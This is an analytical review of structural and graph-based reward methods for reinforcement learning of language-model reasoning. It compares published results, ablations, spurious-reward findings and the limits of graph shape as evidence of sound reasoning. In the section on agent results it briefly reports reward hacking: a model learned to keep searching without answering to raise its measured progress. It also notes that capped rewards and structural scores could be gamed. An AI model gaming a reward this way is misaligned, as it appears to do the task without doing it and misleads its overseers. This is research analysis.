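Under GRPO, SARL gained 7.65 percentage points, or 11.9% in relative terms (the abstract gives 11.6%). It beat the outcome reward by only half a point. Each term of its formula produced most of the gain on its own. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four benchmarks, SARL raised accuracy from 31.7% to 45.8%, and the outcome reward raised it to 46.7%. All the methods shortened the responses, but SARL shortened them least.

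Wang and colleagues trained the same model on about 3,000 open-ended prompts, such as requests for creative writing, planning and advice. They tested it on WildBench, where a language model grades responses to difficult requests from real users. One comparison was with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

| Training | Creative | Planning | Maths | Information | Code | Overall |
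|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 36.2 | 16.4 | 48.7 | 14.7 | 29.9 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 37.8 | 17.1 | 48.4 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| GRPO with EMPO | 51.0 | 36.1 | 17.6 | 45.7 | 12.9 | 29.2 |
| GRPO with SARL | 55.3 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 52.0 | 29.9 | 39.0 |
| PPO with SARL | 57.1 | 45.9 | 27.7 | 53.5 | 30.1 | 40.3 |

These gains are much larger than those of the alternatives and cover every category, but they are largest in code and maths, which often have checkable answers. With PPO, code gained 15 points, compared with 6 for creative writing and 5 for information and advice. So SARL helped least with some of the tasks that most need a reward that doesn't require an answer key.

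Surprisingly, such a crude formula does as well in maths as an answer key. Training evidently didn't make the model shuffle its steps. Its KL divergence, a measure of how far its predictions had moved from the original model's, stayed near zero. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of stable training. It also means a fairly small change in the model produced the whole gain, which could have come from something other than the graph's shape.

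### The Thinking Reward Model

Zhang and colleagues use graphs only to prepare training data. They build a DAG for each of two correct traces for the same question. DeepSeek-V3.2 then compares how efficiently and coherently the traces are organised overall, and how concise and valid their individual steps are.

DeepSeek judges the organisation from a one-sentence summary of each super-node, labelled with its parents, children and depth. It judges the steps by reading the full text of those that lead to the answer, skipping side branches. It then combines the four verdicts into an overall preference. The researchers run each comparison in both orders and keep only pairs with the same winner both times.

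The instructions are more balanced about checking than the rewards for declared graphs were. DeepSeek should penalise both repeated checks that don't advance the argument and a complete absence of checks on a problem complex enough to need them. The check in the pens trace could therefore count for or against the trace, depending on whether DeepSeek treats it as necessary for such a simple sum.

Both traces in a pair have to be correct because the judge otherwise faced awkward choices, such as between good reasoning that ended in a small slip and an unjustified shortcut that happened to give the right answer. The final dataset has 103,000 pairs, drawn from the traces of seven models.

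The Thinking Reward Model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to predict these preferences. It gives each trace a score r, and the probability that trace a beats trace b is

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the trained model needs no graph to score a new trace, it is cheap to use. In one training run, it raised the computing cost by about 11% over an outcome reward alone.

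To measure how much the graphs contributed to the preferences, DeepSeek also compared the traces in 1,497 validation pairs without any graph. Its choice matched the graph-based preference on 1,176 pairs and differed on 89, a 93% match rate when it picked a winner. It called the other 232 pairs ties. The graphs therefore made a difference mostly on pairs that were close without them, and a judge reading the plain text could have supplied most of the labels. The Thinking Reward Model's preferences matched 88.6% of the graph-based labels.

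Using the Thinking Reward Model to choose among finished traces improved accuracy. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B solved 44.7% of problems with one attempt and 64.0% when the reward model chose among 16. On AIME 2025, choosing among 16 attempts raised the larger GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 80.0% to 86.7%, compared with 84.7% and 83.3% when two process reward models chose. The experiment did not test picking the shortest trace or the most common answer, both of which require less compute.

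For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues combine the score with an outcome reward:

R = v × (1 − α + α σ(r))

Here v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 however well organised it is, and a right answer gets between 0.8 and 1. The next table gives average accuracy in percent on five benchmarks of science and general reasoning, then on five maths benchmarks. ReasonFlux is one of the process reward models, used in the same formula.

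| Starting model | Untrained | Outcome reward alone | With ReasonFlux | With the Thinking Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10.4 / 14.6 | 17.3 / 32.5 | 17.5 / 33.3 | 19.4 / 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.3 / 34.5 | 27.9 / 44.0 | 30.1 / 44.5 | 31.1 / 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.2 / 16.3 | 27.9 / 20.4 | 29.8 / 23.2 | 31.8 / 24.2 |

The Thinking Reward Model added 2 to 4 points to the outcome reward's averages in every case. Its gains over ReasonFlux were smaller, between 1 and 2.4 points. Because the Thinking Reward Model judges the content of the steps as well as their organisation, the results don't show how much of the gain came from structure.

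### Does the gate protect accuracy?

Simple arithmetic contradicts Zhang and colleagues' theorem that their gated reward has exactly the same optimal policies (ways for a model to respond) as the outcome reward. If the theorem were true, adding the thinking score could never make a less accurate policy optimal.

With α at 0.2, a policy that always gives the right answer but has thinking scores near 0 after the sigmoid earns a gated reward of about 0.8. A policy that is right only 85% of the time but has scores near 1 earns about 0.85, even though its outcome reward is lower. A model could therefore lose almost 20 percentage points of accuracy and still earn a higher gated reward if its thinking scores improved enough.

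Those scores are extreme. If they were 0.4 and 0.7 instead, the first policy would earn 0.88, and the second would beat it only with an accuracy above about 93.6%. Accuracy and tidiness also don't conflict if the model can achieve both, because the best policy would then give the highest-scoring correct trace for every question. They could conflict if extra checks catch mistakes but lower the thinking score. Training might then remove some checks and leave more mistakes uncaught.

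The proof relies on potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It gives each state (here, the question and the text so far) a number Φ, called its potential. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ discounts later rewards. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave

γᵀ Φ(end) − Φ(start)

where T is the number of moves. The start is the same for every attempt at a question. If the potential at the end is also fixed, usually at zero, the extra reward can't favour one attempt over another.

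In Zhang and colleagues' proof, however, the final potential is the thinking score of the finished trace. This score differs between attempts, so the sum still favours some over others. The bonus is meant to do this, but doing so violates the condition that would make the theorem true.

The proof also sets the potential to zero throughout any attempt that will end in a wrong answer. But a potential has to depend only on the current state, and the text so far doesn't determine the final answer. After step 4 of the pens trace, the model might write 28 or 26.

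A second theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement from one small training update. The limit rises when thinking scores vary more, but it also depends on whether those scores agree with the model's other incentives. If they conflict enough, the limit is negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. Zhang and colleagues argue that the gate prevents such a conflict, but the 85% example shows that it can't always.

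GRPO creates a related problem when it compares attempts within a group. Suppose one attempt is wrong, six are right with thinking scores near 1, and one is right with a score near 0. The average reward is 0.85 and the last attempt earns 0.8, so training makes that correct attempt less likely. Liu and colleagues' stratified clipping avoids this by never giving a right answer a negative advantage.

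In practice, accuracy went up with α at 0.2. But when Zhang and colleagues raised α to 0.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages fell to 28.1% and 43.8%, about what the outcome reward achieved alone. The theorem gives no reason to expect this loss, while the arithmetic suggests that a large α is risky. The gate is still a sensible design, but its safety depends on keeping the bonus small and monitoring accuracy.

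### Credit for established, broken and repaired results

Tasks for AI agents often have several requirements, some of which depend on others. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) represent these requirements as nodes in a graph, where an edge means that one requirement is a prerequisite for another. They set the rules for the edges in advance for each type of task. After an attempt, a language model marks which requirements each step verified, broke or repaired, and a fixed formula turns the marks into rewards.

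In one example, an agent shops for a lotion of a certain size and scent, below a certain price. The size and scent requirements depend on choosing the right type of product, but the price requirement doesn't. If the agent picks a body wash by mistake, it fails the type requirement and its work on size and scent becomes doubtful, but its work on price remains valid.

The potential of the graph after step t is

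Φ(t) = (1/M) Σ Sᵢ(t) wᵢ(t)

where M is the number of requirements. Sᵢ is 1 if requirement i is currently verified and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is 1 unless a prerequisite further back is broken. In that case it is e^(−λd), where d is the distance to the nearest broken prerequisite and λ sets how quickly doubt fades with distance. A step's reward is the change in the potential.

Suppose the agent has verified all four requirements, so the potential is 1. With λ at 1, picking the body wash removes the credit for type and reduces the weights of size and scent to 0.37 each. The potential falls to (0 + 0.37 + 0.37 + 1)/4 = 0.43, so this step earns −0.57. Going back to the lotion earns 0.57.

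Apart from a scaling factor, the rewards for an attempt add up to its final potential, so a model can't gain reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing something. However, Chen and colleagues usually cap each step's reward at 0.3 in either direction, which removes this protection. With the cap, a model loses only 0.3 for picking the body wash. If the annotator marks the repair at one step and the new verification at the next, the potential rises from 0.43 to 0.75 and then to 1. The model receives 0.30 and 0.25 for those steps, so it gains 0.25 overall from the detour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that capping can stop gains and losses from cancelling out, and they do not claim that their reward preserves the optimal policies.

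For maths, the graph is a chain of the intermediate results the problem requires. In the pens problem, these might be the number of packs, the cost and the final answer. Steps 4, 5 and 7 would each earn 1/3 before the cap, while the abandoned attempt and the check would earn nothing.

If step 5 gave the cost as 26, the annotator would mark the cost as broken. But the attempt had no credit to lose for the cost, so the step would earn 0 rather than a negative reward. This may help explain why only 3.5% of rewarded segments were negative for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths, and 1.2% for a larger model. When Chen and colleagues added a penalty for broken results, the smaller model's average fell from 58.2% to 57.1%.

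### Results for agents and maths

The best results came from agent tasks. Chen and colleagues added their reward to GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares different actions taken from the same situation. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded in 96.9% of new games, while one trained equally long with GiGPO alone succeeded in 86.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run. A 7-billion-parameter model had little room to improve and rose only from 98.1% to 98.6%.

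Two experiments tested whether the dependencies matter. In one, on the simulated online shop WebShop, replacing the graph of requirements with a chain in the order of the agent's actions cut success from 63.2% to 49.0%, which is good evidence that they do. In a chain, a mistake about the product type also reduces the credit for unrelated requirements that come later.

The other experiment varied λ, which sets how strongly a broken requirement affects those that depend on it. Success on ALFWorld was 90.2% when dependencies were ignored (λ = 0), 94.3% at λ = 0.5, 91.4% at λ = 1, and 84.2% when all dependent credit was cancelled. Dependent work therefore seems to deserve partial credit while an earlier mistake remains.

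The graph reward alone did badly on a task where the model answers questions by searching documents. The model eventually learned to keep searching without answering, which is reward hacking because it increased its measured progress without finishing the task. Its best version scored 36.9%, below GiGPO's 39.5%. Adding a reward for committing to an answer raised the score to 41.6%.

The gains in maths were small. Training raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average from 57.5% to 58.2%, and a 4-billion-parameter model's from 79.2% to 79.5%. An annotation-based reward for the whole response gave 56.9% and 79.1%, so crediting individual steps seems to have helped the smaller model. But the graph was always a chain, so the experiment can't show whether following dependencies is better than following order.

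The annotator is a weak point. Reviewers checked 54 ALFWorld annotations, chosen to include difficult cases, and found 63% correct, 22% with a minor error and 15% with a major one. When the annotator marked 1,000 failed attempts twice, Cohen's kappa was 0.84 for verified requirements but only 0.68 for broken ones and 0.59 for repairs. The marks are therefore least consistent for breaks and repairs, which distinguish this method from counting milestones. The annotator also receives the outcome of each attempt and, for maths, a reference answer, so the method cannot replace an answer key in maths.

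### Credit for steps that later steps use

A related method gives credit to the steps of the trace rather than to the requirements of the task. In *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model label each edge as support, context or restatement. A credit of 1 starts at the final answer and moves back to its parent steps, then to their parents. Support edges carry the most credit, context edges carry less, and restatement edges carry none.

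In the pens trace, step 7 passes its full credit to step 5. Step 5 splits it equally between steps 1 and 4, and step 4 passes its half on to step 1. Steps 1, 5 and 7 each end with a credit of 1, and step 4 ends with 0.5. The abandoned attempt and the check get 0. Each step divides its credit among its parents, so declaring extra parents doesn't create more credit.

But Zhou and colleagues point out that a wrong step can support everything after it, so they also measure how much each step raises or lowers the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. They use both measures to set how much of the attempt's advantage each step receives. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.7 points over GRPO on four maths benchmarks and used 8% to 31% fewer tokens.

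### How each reward responds to an error

The next table applies the four rewards to two cases. In the first, step 5 of the pens trace gives 26 and the model answers 26. The second is the abandoned attempt in the original, correct trace.

| Reward | If the model answers 26 | Effect of the abandoned attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The score hardly changes | Can raise or lower the score |
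| Zhang and colleagues | The whole attempt earns 0 | Probably lowers the bonus |
| Chen and colleagues | Step 4 keeps its credit; steps 5 and 7 earn none | No reward and no penalty |
| Zhou and colleagues | Training mainly penalises the steps behind the answer, especially those that made 28 less likely | Less reinforcement than the steps behind the answer |

The error hardly changes SARL's reward, because "7 × 4 = 26" is so similar to "7 × 4 = 28" that the two would probably fall in the same cluster. SARL also doesn't use the final answer, which comes after the thinking. Chen and colleagues' reward is the most lenient, since it still gives credit for the correct number of packs. That seems right, because the method was sound up to that point.

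Bad reasoning is harder to catch when the answer is right. Suppose the model calculates 4 × 6 + 4 = 28. SARL again cannot detect the problem. The Thinking Reward Model might detect it, but could reduce the reward by at most 0.2. Zhou and colleagues' method could even reinforce the calculation, because writing 28 makes the answer 28 more likely. Chen and colleagues' annotator compares the trace with a reference solution, so it has the best chance of detecting that the trace never established the number of packs.

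That advantage disappears on open-ended tasks with no reference solution. Chen and colleagues have not tested their method on such tasks, and warn that the requirements in them may have no clear dependencies. Of these four rewards, only SARL has been used on tasks like creative writing and advice, but it is also the least able to distinguish a good argument from a bad one whose graph has the same shape.

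## Do the gains come from the structure?

A model trained with a structural reward can improve for reasons unrelated to graphs. Its training may also include examples from a stronger model, an outcome reward and pressure to write less. Ablations, which repeat the training with one component added or removed, help separate these causes. So far, their evidence is clearer for teaching models a graph format than for rewarding the graph's shape.

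### Adding and removing rewards

For GoT-R1, Li and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B and added one component at a time. The right-hand column gives their percentages as numbers of questions out of the 1,319 in the GSM8K test.

| Training | Accuracy | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.78% | 1,237 |
| Fine-tuning on graphs | 93.71% | 1,236 |
| The same, then a task reward | 94.31% | 1,244 |
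| The same, plus the graph reward | 94.31% | 1,244 |
| The same, plus the length penalty | 95.07% | 1,254 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary text, then a task reward | 93.10% | 1,228 |
| All the rewards, without fine-tuning | 90.75% | 1,197 |

The graph reward added no correct answers, while the length penalty added ten. The original model also ran out of space on 28 questions, more than the total gain of 17. Shorter answers could therefore explain the whole improvement.

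GSM8K is a weak test of the graph reward, though. Its problems are short, and the model already solved most of them. Each score also has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.6 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a half-point benefit. The graph format looks more useful, since the model got 16 more questions right with it than with ordinary text under the same task reward.

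Liu and colleagues ran similar tests on Qwen3-8B-Base, using harder problems:

| Training | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary text | 76.45% | 67.80% | 31.50% |
| Fine-tuning on graphs | 81.60% | 75.00% | 40.00% |
| Plain GRPO | 88.75% | 79.85% | 43.80% |
| Full method, with five structural rewards | 91.20% | 82.50% | 46.67% |
| Full method without reachability | 87.45% | 79.30% | 40.15% |
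| Full method without reachability or backward search | 83.12% | 76.55% | 35.80% |

Fine-tuning on graphs beat fine-tuning on ordinary text by 5 to 8.5 points. The two sets of examples covered the same problems, but Qwen3-Max had checked the graphs and redone the faulty ones. The gain may therefore come from the graph format or just from cleaner examples.

The full method's lead over plain GRPO was smaller, between 2.4 and 2.9 points. On AIME 2024, with 30 problems and 16 attempts at each, chance could easily produce a gap of 3 points. Chance is less likely to explain a lead on all three benchmarks, but variation between training runs could.

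The last two rows are odd. Using all five structural rewards beat plain GRPO, but removing the reachability reward, which is given for having any path from the start to the answer, made the method worse than plain GRPO on every benchmark. When Liu and colleagues also removed the backward-search reward, AIME accuracy fell to 35.80%, below the model's 40.00% before any reinforcement learning. Yet one of the remaining rewards, for the share of tokens on a path to the answer, measures nearly the same thing as backward search. The rewards may interact in complicated ways, or results may vary a lot between training runs.

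Structural rewards had a much clearer effect on length. Adding the connectivity reward and the reward for tokens on a path to the answer cut the average AIME response from 22,500 tokens to 7,040, while accuracy rose from 43.25% to 46.67%. Cutting two-thirds of the text without losing accuracy is useful. But responses were limited to about 32,000 tokens, and many probably reached that limit when the average was 22,500, so some of the extra accuracy may have come from finishing in time.

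### How large are SARL's gains?

SARL trains without an outcome reward, so it should be a cleaner test of structure. Its average on the four maths benchmarks was only 0.5 to 1.0 points higher than the averages for training with an outcome reward and for the other two methods that don't use an answer key. Differences this small could be noise if the benchmarks have few questions.

On AIME 2025, Wang and colleagues tested 30 problems with eight attempts at each. SARL got 110 of the 240 attempts right, and the outcome reward got 112. If the attempts were independent, SARL's standard error would be

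√(0.458 × 0.542 / 240) = 0.032

or 3.2 points. The difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the scores of all four trained models, from 42.9% to 46.7%, are statistically indistinguishable. Predicting performance on new problems is harder still, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If the model always solved some problems and never solved the others, the standard error would be about 9 points.

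The average over four benchmarks is only somewhat more precise, because AIME and AMC make up half of it with just 70 problems between them. By the same calculation, each method's average has a standard error of about 1 point, and the difference between two methods has one of about 1.4. SARL's lead over the alternatives is well within that range, but its gain of 7.65 points over the untrained model is well outside it, so the trained model really was better on these tests.

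These calculations leave out the variation between training runs. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) shows that results from a few runs can mislead. In six training runs of Qwen3-1.7B, a filter for choosing training questions beat ordinary GRPO by 1 point, with a p-value of 0.033. In a preregistered repeat with 18 new random seeds, the difference was −0.04 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.1. The structural results above appear to come from single runs.

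Wang and colleagues also trained with each half of SARL's formula alone. Rewarding clustering gave 71.97%, achieving 98% of the full gain, and rewarding short paths gave 70.96%, achieving 84%. They conclude that both halves capture useful structure. But adding links to a graph tends to increase clustering and shorten paths, so the two rewards favor similar graphs. Rewards based on an answer key, a majority vote and agreement in meaning also produced nearly the same improvement. Since such different rewards gave similar results, the improvement may come from something all the training runs had in common.

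### Learning to finish in time

They shared a limit on response length, which Wang and colleagues set at 8,192 tokens during training. The untrained model averaged 7,728 tokens on AIME 2025, which suggests that the test had a similar limit and that many responses hit it. A response that gets cut off usually contains no final answer, so a model could score higher just by finishing sooner. Every training method shortened the AIME responses, by 431 to 1,250 tokens on average.

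SARL could teach this without an answer key. It scores the text inside the model's thinking block. If a response runs out of space before the marker that ends this block, the program may find no steps to score and give it a low reward. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether this happens, but their step counts fit this explanation. They report about 21 steps per AIME response before training, or one for every 370 tokens. In an example from another benchmark, the same model wrote 11 steps in 982 tokens, or one for every 90. Counting unfinished responses as having no steps would lower the AIME average in this way, although AIME steps may simply be longer.

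The open-ended tasks show a similar pattern. EMPO and DPO produced no real improvement on WildBench and barely changed response length, while SARL raised the score substantially and shortened responses by about 15%. Wang and colleagues are right that the gains can't come from longer responses, but they don't rule out a benefit from shorter ones. Repeating the tests with a much higher length limit, and reporting how many responses reach it, would help to check this.

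### What random rewards can do

The most important missing comparison is with a reward that contains no information, because even such a reward can raise accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Training with correct labels instead raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding only incorrect answers by 24.1, and rewarding any response with a boxed answer by 13.8.

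They attribute the result with random rewards to GRPO's limit on each update. With their settings, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% in one round of updates. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.85 can never reach it, because its limit would be 1.02. The limit therefore restrains rare tokens more than common ones, so even random rewards gradually strengthen what the model already tends to do.

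One of those tendencies was useful in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. About 61% of the responses with code were correct, compared with at most 35% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to above 90%. When Shao and colleagues removed the update limit, random rewards no longer helped on average, though individual runs varied widely.

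"Spurious Rewards" tested ten models on maths: two from Qwen2.5-Math, two from the general Qwen2.5 family, four from Llama 3 and two from OLMo2. Only the Qwen2.5-Math models clearly gained from random rewards. Most Llama and OLMo models gained nothing from spurious rewards or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math, the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which was newer than the models.

Rewards for form alone could also raise accuracy. One reward gave full marks to any response that didn't repeat a string more than ten times, and it helped the Qwen2.5-Math models but not the other models. A structural reward could likewise work by discouraging a bad habit that has little to do with how the steps depend on each other.

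The starting score was also unusually easy to improve. Adding meaningless Latin placeholder text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training, almost as large a gain as from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a better prompt alone.

### The debate over spurious rewards

Researchers have reproduced the basic result but disagree about its cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model and attributes it to contamination, meaning the Qwen model had already seen test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers. Memorization would fit the weak results on AIME 2025.

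*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) puts more weight on entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. It says that the update limit mainly changes entropy under random rewards. It also argues that its training problems were not in Qwen2.5-Math's data. The test problems could still have been in that data, so the two explanations could both be partly right.

Code and memorised maths can't explain every gain from spurious rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, where it almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on sequences of random tokens. The results depended sharply on whether a maths instruction accompanied the tokens, and the same was true of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training can apparently strengthen useful behaviour even when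 the question that prompts it is meaningless.

The choice of training questions matters too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), random rewards improved Qwen models when the questions came from the narrow set that Shao and colleagues used. With a broad mix of questions, the models barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC.

None of this proves that random rewards would match SARL. Shao and colleagues didn't test Qwen3, and the Qwen2.5 models that had already been through reinforcement learning hardly improved under any reward, including correct labels. Qwen3-4B, which Wang and colleagues used, had also learned to reason before they trained it, but it still gained about 7 points from correct labels, so the results from those Qwen2.5 models don't show how it would respond to random rewards. However, Wang and colleagues trained on a narrow set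 of AIME problems, the kind of setting where random rewards have worked. Shao and colleagues also found that TTRL, one of the methods SARL narrowly beat, often fails outside the Qwen family.

Structure could also be a weak but real signal. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and describe how much useful signal remains with the formula

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

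Suppose a structural score approves 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. J is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the model should still learn in the right direction, at about a tenth of the normal speed. A coin toss has a J of 0, which in theory produces only drift. The formula assumes random errors, but a model can learn to produce a graph shape that earns rewards for wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi found that such errors can stall or reverse progress.

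### Scrambled examples

The best evidence that structure matters comes from training models to imitate reasoning traces. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from a reasoning model, then repeated the training with damaged versions of those traces. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

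| Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

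(The original table lists 56.7% for the untrained model, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Training on traces with wrong answers lowered scores by about 3 points, while shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit of training. The model trained on shuffled traces still wrote long responses full of reflective phrases. More than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. It had copied the style of the steps without learning to put them in a sensible order.

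The claim that structure matters and content doesn't goes too far, since replacing every digit ruined the model. The experiments also don't fully separate the two. A trace with a wrong final answer may contain mostly valid steps, and inserting a step from another problem changes both structure and content. Still, shuffling the steps keeps the content of each one and does far more damage than most of the changes to content.

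This result and the advantage of graph-format fine-tuning in Liu and colleagues' ablation both support teaching models with coherent examples, but neither shows that rewarding graph shape would produce coherence. A model trained by imitation copies complete traces in which a capable model produced the structure and content together, whereas a model trained with a reward writes its own traces and learns whatever raises the score. SARL's formula could score the shuffled examples higher than the coherent ones, since random order greatly raised the score in the earlier 100-step example.

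### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would change only the reward and keep the model, training questions, fine-tuning and token limit the same. For SARL, the main comparison would be with shuffled scores. The program would calculate the structural scores for all eight attempts at a question, then randomly reassign them among those attempts. GRPO would use the same set of numbers and make updates of a similar size, but each score would no longer depend on the trace it was assigned to. If accuracy rose as much as before, the shape of the graphs could not be responsible.

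Another group of models, rewarded only for finishing within the limit, would test whether brevity explains the gains. That reward would be adjusted until their responses were about as long as SARL's. To test whether the links matter, the program could score each trace after randomly rewiring its graph, keeping the number of nodes and links the same. Chen and colleagues' WebShop experiment, which replaced a graph of requirements with a chain and lost 14 points, came close to this test. For methods with an outcome reward, such as GoT-R1 and the Graph Reasoning Paradigm, every group would keep that reward and only the structural part would change.

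The experiment should include Llama and OLMo models as well as Qwen, and test them on problems written after the models were trained. It would also need many runs to measure small differences. In the 18-seed comparison described above, the interval for the planned contrast extended 0.8 points in each direction. With the same variation, it would take about 46 seeds to narrow that to half a point, the size of SARL's lead over the outcome reward. Testing whether shuffled scores can reproduce most of SARL's 7.65-point gain is more important and would take far fewer seeds.

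## Do structural scores measure whether reasoning is sound?

Even if a structural reward raises accuracy, the reasoning behind the extra right answers may be unsound, with a false premise or a step that doesn't follow.

### Right answers with wrong steps

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often solutions with correct final answers contain a false step. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, in numbered steps. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of the 237 solutions, two AI models debated the same question for all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements. The final answer was right in 154 solutions, all of which would get full marks from an outcome reward, but 24 of them (16%) contained a false step.

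Some of the 24 errors may have been harmless, because the labels mark the first false claim even if the model later drops that approach. If step 2 of the pens trace gave 4/6 as 0.76, that would count as an error, even though the answer doesn't depend on that step. A graph helps here because it shows that step 2 has no path to step 7.

Other errors are more serious. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) had people annotate olympiad solutions, and most of the flaws they found behind right answers were logical fallacies and guesses. Ling and colleagues separate errors inside a step from faults in organisation, such as missing or redundant steps. They also tested whether knowing the right answer helps a model find faulty steps, using four models and three kinds of fault. Knowing the answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the gain in the twelfth was tiny. Ling and colleagues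 conclude that the flaws are structural, but that doesn't follow, because the answer may be little help in checking the steps that lead to it.

Yeadon and colleagues ran a similar test with eight models as checkers. Giving them the correct answer raised their balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty traces flagged and the share of clean ones passed, so guessing scores 0.5.) The checkers caught 30 percentage points more of the traces with wrong answers, but their detection of traces with a right answer and a false step changed by −8 points, with an interval from −20 to +3. When the researchers presented a trace's own wrong answer as correct, seven of the checkers flagged those traces 66 points less often. The checkers were largely comparing each trace's final answer with the one they were given. Adding an answer key to a structural score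 therefore doesn't solve the problem of detecting false steps behind right answers, because neither the key nor the score tests whether the steps are true.

Soundness is also a much stricter standard than having mostly correct steps. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human graders checked 1,860 steps from solutions to hard, open-ended maths problems and marked 58% of them correct. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. A score that averages over steps could therefore look respectable even when nearly all the solutions are unsound.

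### Why shape cannot settle validity

A wrong calculation doesn't change the graph of the pens trace, even if the model uses the wrong result in its answer. For example, step 5 could read "7 × 4 = 24", step 6 could read "Check: 24/7 = 4" and step 7 could give the answer as 24 pounds. This trace would have the same graph as the original, so even a better formula or a larger classifier couldn't distinguish them from the graph alone.

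Making one step of a sound trace false, without changing its parents, makes the trace unsound but leaves its graph the same. So no shape guarantees soundness. No acyclic shape rules it out either, because any DAG can be filled in with sound steps. Each starting node can state a fact from the question, and each later node can repeat what its parents stated. Every step would then follow from its parents, though the trace would be useless as a solution.

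The graph's shape can still expose some defects when the program also has a little information about the nodes. The clearest is a conclusion that nothing leads to. If step 7, the answer, had no parent, a simple search would find the defect as long as the program could distinguish the answer from the given facts. A missing premise is harder to detect. Step 5 needs two sources because it multiplies two quantities, but only its text shows that. The labels in the Graph Reasoning Paradigm supply a rough version of this information, since a step labeled "aggregate" must have at least two parents.

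Unused steps, such as the check in the pens trace, are easy to find, but they don't make an argument unsound.

Circular support, where a model uses A to establish B and then B to establish A, is hard to detect in most of these graphs. *DAG-Math* (2025) lets each step depend only on lower-numbered steps, so its graphs cannot contain loops. A circular argument instead appears as a chain of A, B and A again. A program can detect the circularity only if it recognises that the first and last steps make the same claim, which requires reading their text. CoT2Graph does merge repeated steps, but a legitimate check of an earlier step can then create a loop too.

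### Evidence from individual steps

These limits would matter less if models that made false statements also tended to organise their reasoning badly. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* tests this most directly, by having a graph network classify each step using the typed edges and positions but none of the text. GPT-5 Mini supplied the labels. The network recognised 66.5% of redundant steps and 65.2% of relevant ones, but only 7.9% of steps with errors and 7.0% of partly wrong steps.

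Errors may also be rare in this dataset, in which case a network could do well in training by labeling nearly every step correct. And GPT-5 Mini judged each step independently of the others, so a true statement that didn't follow from its parents counted as correct. The experiment therefore shows that structure is a poor guide to errors like 7 × 4 = 24, but not whether it helps to find bad inferences between true statements.

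One structural sign did accompany errors. After merging repeated steps, the researchers had a program put the steps in an order where each came after its prerequisites. When steps depended on each other in a loop, the program had to ignore a prerequisite to continue. This happened about 7 percentage points more often at steps with errors than at correct ones. The difference is consistent with the idea that models make more mistakes when they state a result before they have what they need for it, but it is small.

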